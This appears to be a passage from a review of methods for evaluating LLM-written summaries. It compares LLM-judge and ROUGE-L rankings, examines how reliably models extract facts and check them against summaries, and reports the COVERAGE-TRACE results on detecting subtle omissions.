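| Financial | Single | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Government | Single | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Financial | Grouped | GPT-4.1-mini | Internal-L |
| Government | Grouped | GPT-4.1-mini | Internal-L |

Internal-L is one of ServiceNow's models. The judge and ROUGE-L ranked different models first, so the choice of metric can decide which model wins, but this disagreement doesn't show which metric is right. For single government documents, the judge's top model led ROUGE-L's top model by only 9.44 to 9.37.

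ROUGE-L was also about twice as high on government reports as on earnings calls, with best single-document scores of 0.228 and 0.111. Fahimi and colleagues describe the summaries as comparable in quality. The judge's top ratings were almost equal, but these are the same compressed ratings that the researchers distrust. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE scores from different kinds of text aren't comparable, since references differ in how much of the source's wording they reuse.

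Under the 100-word limit, the judge's ratings for avoiding hallucination also fell, from nearly 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. After inspecting 30 low-scoring summaries, Fahimi and colleagues concluded that the judge was treating omissions as fabrications. It had compared each summary with a reference of 450 to 600 words, so a true statement that left out a law's number and date could look unsupported. This error is serious because any short summary must omit things. But it may not fully explain the lower ratings, since on the scaffold's own accuracy check three models scored at least 0.96 while the two in-house models scored only 0.81 and 0.73.

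In this setting, the spread of the new scores shrank to 0.14 for FPS and 0.08 for QPS. The judge's average ratings now differed by more than two points out of ten. The judge rated Internal-L highest, even though it broke the word limit most often. It had the lowest FPS. The plain shares of main and supporting facts separated the models better than FPS did here, and they are easier to interpret.

### How reliably models extract and check facts

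All these methods depend on the quality of the list. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o filter its own facts, then had three graduate students with relevant expertise check its judgements on 1,185 of them. The students agreed with 99% of its judgements that a fact was true to the source and 90% of its judgements that a fact was significant. Sung and colleagues report that more than 98% of their extracted facts were accurate. Neither team's figures show how many important facts the models failed to list, which matters more here because a summary loses nothing by omitting a fact that isn't on the list, even if that fact is the verdict.

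In some tests, models also check facts against summaries about as well as people do. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 98% against expert labels, compared with 87% for crowd workers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on present facts and accuracy on absent facts.) In *Summary of a Haystack*, GPT-4o's coverage scores correlated with human scores at 0.72, and people's scores correlated with one another at 0.77.

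Checking a summary's sentences against the source is harder, since the source is longer. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports that the human fact labels in *UniSumEval* had a balanced accuracy of only 80% against two experts' labels, and that a new procedure raised this to 93%.

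A checker's mistakes can hide real differences in coverage. Sung and colleagues tested DeBERTa on statements about short stretches of conversation. At their chosen setting, it accepted 88% of the statements that the conversation supported, but also 36% of those that it didn't. If it made errors at the same rates when checking facts against summaries, a summary with a true coverage of c would get a measured coverage of

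0.88c + 0.36(1 − c).

A summary that kept 20% of the facts would score 0.46 and one that kept 50% would score 0.62, so the measured difference would be about half the real one. Summaries are tidier than conversations, so the error rates for them are probably lower.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used a more demanding test, with 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one omitted a single fact, such as a quantity, a reason or a qualification. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best conventional checker, a version of DeBERTa, reached 0.64, while counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary reached 0.61. These checkers were small, so stronger models might do much better, but the result suggests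 that high accuracy on easier lists doesn't carry over to subtle omissions.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary includes a fact by changing that fact in the source. If a report says that nearly three quarters of schools performed well, they change this to two thirds and measure how far the probability a language model assigns to the summary falls. It should fall further if the summary includes the figure. With scores averaged over up to three replacements per fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 with four different models. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability. When they subtracted this effect from the scores based on a single replacement, AUROC fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62, so much of what the method had detected was the change in wording rather than the change in meaning.
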